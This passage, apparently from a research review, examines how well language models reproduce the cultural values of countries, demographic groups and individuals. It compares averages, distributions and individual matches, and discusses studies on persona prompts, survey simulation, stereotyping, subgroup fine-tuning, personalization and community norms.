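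AlKhamissi and colleagues never gave the models a person's nationality alone, so their results can't show whether the social details helped.

### Averages, distributions and individuals

AlKhamissi and colleagues scored each model answer against one person's answer. Most studies of cultural alignment use a group's average instead, and some use its distribution, the share of people who choose each option. A model that matches one of these may not match the others.

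Suppose four women of the same age, education, religion and town rate how justifiable divorce is from 1 to 5, and their ratings are 1, 1, 5 and 5. The table shows how three models would score. The error in the distribution is the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average amount the model's answers would have to change to produce the right mix, regardless of which woman gets which answer.

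| Model's answers for the four women | Error in the average | Error in the distribution | Average error per woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 4, 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The model that always answers 3 matches the women's average, but none of them gave that answer, as in the earlier example of a population split between 9 and 2. The model that answers 5, 5, 1, 1 reproduces the mix of opinions exactly, but its answer for each woman is as wrong as the scale allows. The remaining model is the only one with the wrong average, yet it would make the best assistant for any of the women.

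An average may be enough for comparing countries, but a simulated opinion poll needs to reflect the distribution of opinions, and a personal assistant needs to reflect the individual's. The four women also share a profile, so no model could distinguish them using it alone.

A model can match the distribution of a population's answers on every question and still simulate unrealistic people. Suppose half of a population is religious and opposes divorce, and the other half is neither religious nor opposed to it. A model could simulate equal numbers of religious people who accept divorce and secular people who oppose it, and the answers to both questions would still split evenly.

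In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested six models for this problem on two surveys of Americans. For each real respondent, they measured the distance across 100 questions to the most similar simulated respondent and to the most similar other real respondent. They then compared the 95th percentiles of the two distances, to focus on the people whom the simulation matched worst. A ratio of 1 means the simulated people match real respondents as well as a second sample of real people would.

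The models' ratios were 1.20 to 1.28 on the WVS and 1.28 to 1.37 on an election survey. Picking each answer independently at random, in the right proportions, gave 1.16 and 1.25. A statistical model that also reproduced the correlations between pairs of questions gave 1.04 and 1.09. Both methods had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they used in the test. Still, the language models did poorly, since even answers picked independently were a better match.

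### Whether more detail helps

Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, made the comparison that was missing in 2024 by varying what the prompt revealed about each survey respondent. Two small models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, answered 42 European Social Survey questions in place of 685 respondents from each of 30 countries.

When profiles included only gender, age and birth year, the typical correlation between simulated and real national averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. Richer profiles, with details such as income, education and political leaning, brought no consistent improvement.

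Within countries, the simulated answers had almost no relation to those of the people they stood for. This can happen if a model answers every Swedish profile using much the same idea of Sweden. The simulated national averages weren't very accurate either, since averaging the figures for a country's neighbors gave better estimates than any of the prompts.

Larger models might make better use of the details. The profiles also mentioned respondents' party ties without naming the party, which removed a strong clue to their opinions. But the details did contain useful information. Using the same survey, Wightman and colleagues found that they could better explain whose answers were close to a model's when they considered social background as well as country.

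### Making people more typical than they are

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, asked whether profiles improve a model's scores by erasing differences among a group's members. They gave seven models the age, education, occupation, continent, socioeconomic status and immigration status of 1,000 WVS respondents, without naming a country, and asked 55 survey questions for each person. They used two main measures:

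- **Alignment** is the correlation between a person's 55 answers and the model's answers for that person, averaged over everyone.
- **The homogenization rate** is the share of people for whom the model's answers are closer to the center of their group than their own answers are. The center is the group's median answer to each question.

If a random member of the same group answered for each person, the homogenization rate would be about 50%, because the person and the substitute would be equally likely to be nearer the center. A rate above that means the model makes people look more typical than they are.

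The table also shows results with a conversation in place of the profile. Each alignment figure for conversations is the average of two sets, one about careers and one about investments.

| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Alignment, conversation | Homogenization, profile | Homogenization, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28.0% | 19.5% |
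| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55.3% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.599 | 0.550 | 0.585 | 69.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83.2% | 71.7% |
| QwQ 32B | 0.400 | 0.614 | 0.581 | 66.9% | 52.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.547 | 0.606 | 0.532 | 79.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 80.8% | 32.4% |

Profiles raised alignment for five of the seven models, and all five had homogenization rates above 50%. Zhong and colleagues shuffled people among the groups 10,000 times. For these five models, the real groups had higher rates than at least 95% of the shuffled ones on each of the six attributes used to define groups. The models therefore moved people toward their own group and not only toward the middle of the whole sample, although the test doesn't show how much they moved people toward each.

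Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but a high rate can also result from a sensible guess. The rate measures how typical a model makes people look, not how accurately it predicts their answers. In the example of the four women, a model that answers 3 for everyone has a rate of 100%, even though 3 is the best guess it can make when given only the profile they share. The model that is completely wrong about every woman has a rate of 0%, because its answers are exactly as far from the center as theirs are.

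With conversations, homogenization fell for every model, from 66% to 44% on average, and Zhong and colleagues conclude that conversations preserve individuality better than labels do. But alignment also fell for most models. GPT-5.1's answers became much less typical of the person's group, but they also matched the person less well.

This is probably because GPT-5 wrote the user's side of these conversations from the same demographic profiles, so they contained little or nothing about the real respondents' values. Zhong and colleagues also used 80 real conversations, and three of four models gave less typical answers with these than with profiles. That test measured how far the answers were from the group's center, but not how close they were to the user's own answers.

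Describing a person's values may work better than listing their demographics. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that value descriptions gave lower errors in simulated surveys than age, gender, education and nationality did. Naming the person's country made a large difference when the prompt contained only demographics, but a modest one when it described their values. Nationality seems to partly substitute for information about values. However, a description of someone's values is already close to an answer to a values question, so it should have an advantage.

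### Large contrasts and small ones

Prompts also differ in what they ask a model to do with a label. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of mentioning a country. Four models answered 101 WVS questions for 13 countries, in a language spoken in each country. The table shows how much closer each prompt brought the answers to the country's distribution, compared with asking in English without naming a country. Distances run from 0 to 1, and a negative number means the answers moved further away.

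| Model | "I am from [country]" | "Answer as if you are from [country]" | "How do you think someone from [country] would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a prediction worked best for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6, which did about equally well with all three prompts. When a user mentions being from Jordan, as in the first prompt, a model may still be right to answer as it otherwise would, because the user hasn't asked for a typical Jordanian opinion.

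Most of the distance remained even with the best prompts. GPT-5.4's predictions reduced it from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable because each model gave one answer per question, which can't match a divided population. In the example of the four women, any single answer is 2 points from the distribution.

Predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China. GPT-5.4's gains were much smaller for the United States (0.025), Canada (0.018) and Great Britain (0.010). Wedgwood and colleagues conclude that models handle large differences between countries more easily than small ones. A model's answers also have less room to improve when they start close to a country's own, as Eren and colleagues' results for Jordan and the United States showed. But that can't explain why Qwen's predictions moved away from all three English- and French-speaking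 countries.

All four models adjusted well on religion, where countries differ in obvious ways, but less well on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust in India and missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. Groups within countries, which Wedgwood and colleagues didn't test, may be harder still if the differences between them are smaller and less well known.

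### Training models on narrower groups

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) changes the model itself and can change how it answers everyone. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) sorted WVS respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They asked three models 100 times per group how important God is in the person's life, from 1 to 10, and compared the models' answers with the distribution of the group's survey answers.

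The errors before training were large. For American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, for example, the Polish model Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time, while 37% of actual men in that group answered 10.

Czolgowski and Iyasele then fine-tuned Bielik on the five groups it matched worst, all of them American. They used 1,180 examples from questions that weren't about religion, to avoid teaching it the answers. The average distance for the five groups fell from 0.34 to 0.28, but for Chinese groups it rose from 0.17 to 0.25. The five worst-matched groups were now all Chinese, and four of them were made up of people aged 65 or over.

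Among the 58 groups that Czolgowski and Iyasele hadn't trained on, most Slovak groups improved while most Chinese ones got worse. These opposite changes are partly why the average change wasn't statistically significant, and overall scores alone would not have shown them.

Czolgowski and Iyasele think Bielik learned how certain kinds of Americans answer surveys in general. It may instead have just learned to choose higher numbers. That would bring its answers closer to those of Americans and Slovaks, who tend to rate God as important, and further from those of Chinese people, about half of whom answer 1.

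Their other trained model fits this simpler explanation. After they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on five Chinese groups, it matched four of those groups less closely and most American groups more closely. For Chinese men aged 65 or over with a medium level of education, its ratings of God's importance were already higher than the men's own, and they rose further.

The training examples also contained only each group's most common answer. This teaches a model one opinion per group, even if the goal is to reproduce the group's whole distribution of answers. Because Czolgowski and Iyasele tested a single question, the side effects could differ on other topics.

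*Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* (2026) describes a similar effort within one country, Singapore. Fine-tuned models also improved on groups left out of the training data, which is encouraging because no survey could cover every combination of ethnicity, age and education. But some groups gained more than others, even though the training data weighted them equally, and the training could make existing biases worse.

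*CuMA* (2026) proposes keeping groups from interfering with each other by training several small add-ons, rather than adjusting one model for everyone. The method chooses among the add-ons by the user's profile, such as "a 55-year-old Buddhist resident of Thailand". In principle, a correction for Americans could then leave the answers for Chinese people unchanged. But the method would still treat two 55-year-old Buddhist residents of Thailand the same way, even if they disagreed with each other.

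### The person as the unit

One response is to learn what each user values instead of assigning users to groups. A user's culture would then matter only through what that user said and wanted. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a finding that demographic details explained less than 10% of the variance in people's judgments on most subjective language tasks, so even a detailed demographic profile would miss most of the differences in their judgments.

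Wang cites research that provides some evidence that learning about individuals works. Models received a person's own interview or survey answers and then predicted that person's other answers. They matched people's answers 82% to 86% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of their answers, a model at 85% of that level would be right about 68% of the time. These models also had smaller gaps in accuracy between racial and ideological groups than models given only demographics.

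Few chatbot users will sit for an interview, however, and a new user has no history. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that collecting enough data on each user is costly. The data that companies can collect easily, such as which of two replies a user prefers, may also reveal little about that user's values. Yao and colleagues examined the reasons people gave for such choices in conversations about values and controversial topics. Only 11% mentioned agreement with their values, while 56% mentioned how helpful the reply was.

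Even a person's earlier answers may not be enough to predict their next one. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both told Yao and colleagues that media companies should be held responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean was mainly concerned with accuracy and the Chinese participant with social order. They might well disagree about an accurate report that could cause unrest.

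People also apply their values differently from one situation to another. Participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire correctly predicted only 53% of their choices between two values in concrete situations, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Yao and colleagues used a language model to translate between the two sets of values, which may have lowered the figure. But priorities also changed with the subject, and on average participants put conformity ahead of independence in questions about law and social justice, and far behind it in questions about their own life choices.

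Privacy is another difficulty, because the facts that distinguish someone from others with the same profile are often sensitive. EU data protection law gives special protection to information about religious beliefs, political opinions and health, which would all help a model predict a person's values. A grieving user may be glad that a chatbot remembers their faith, but someone who has left their family's religion may not want a record of that on a shared computer. Wingate and colleagues suggest asking users when the subject comes up, which requires storing less information but means users have to answer more questions.

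### Norms between people

A model that knows only a user's own values can't answer questions about social norms, because a norm consists of what people expect of each other. Suppose someone asks how much money to give at a colleague's wedding in Seoul. They may think cash is a tasteless gift, but that doesn't tell the model what the couple and the other guests expect.

Yao and colleagues consider communities a necessary level between one standard for everyone and a separate one for each person. Their dataset, Re³Culture, has more than 700 participants from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, chosen by criteria including nationality, ethnicity, language, family background and self-identification. All four communities are still countries, so the study improves how researchers sample a country more than it tests an alternative to grouping people by country.

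Who takes part also matters a lot. On a values questionnaire, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 on average, nearly as much as the countries themselves differed (0.354). Averages from small groups are less precise, which probably exaggerates the differences within countries. Even so, a sample of young city dwellers could misrepresent South Korea.

Yao and colleagues asked participants what they valued themselves and what they thought their community expected. The two sets of answers were similar but not identical. Borah and colleagues found a similar gap in Brazil, where participants recognized a norm about queues that most of them wouldn't follow. Developers who collect only one kind of answer have to decide whether they want a model to represent community expectations or personal values.

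When models simulated members of these communities, their answers varied less than people's did. In nearly all cases, the models' answers were also closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued. Such a model may give good advice about what wedding gift the community expects but be wrong about what the couple would like.
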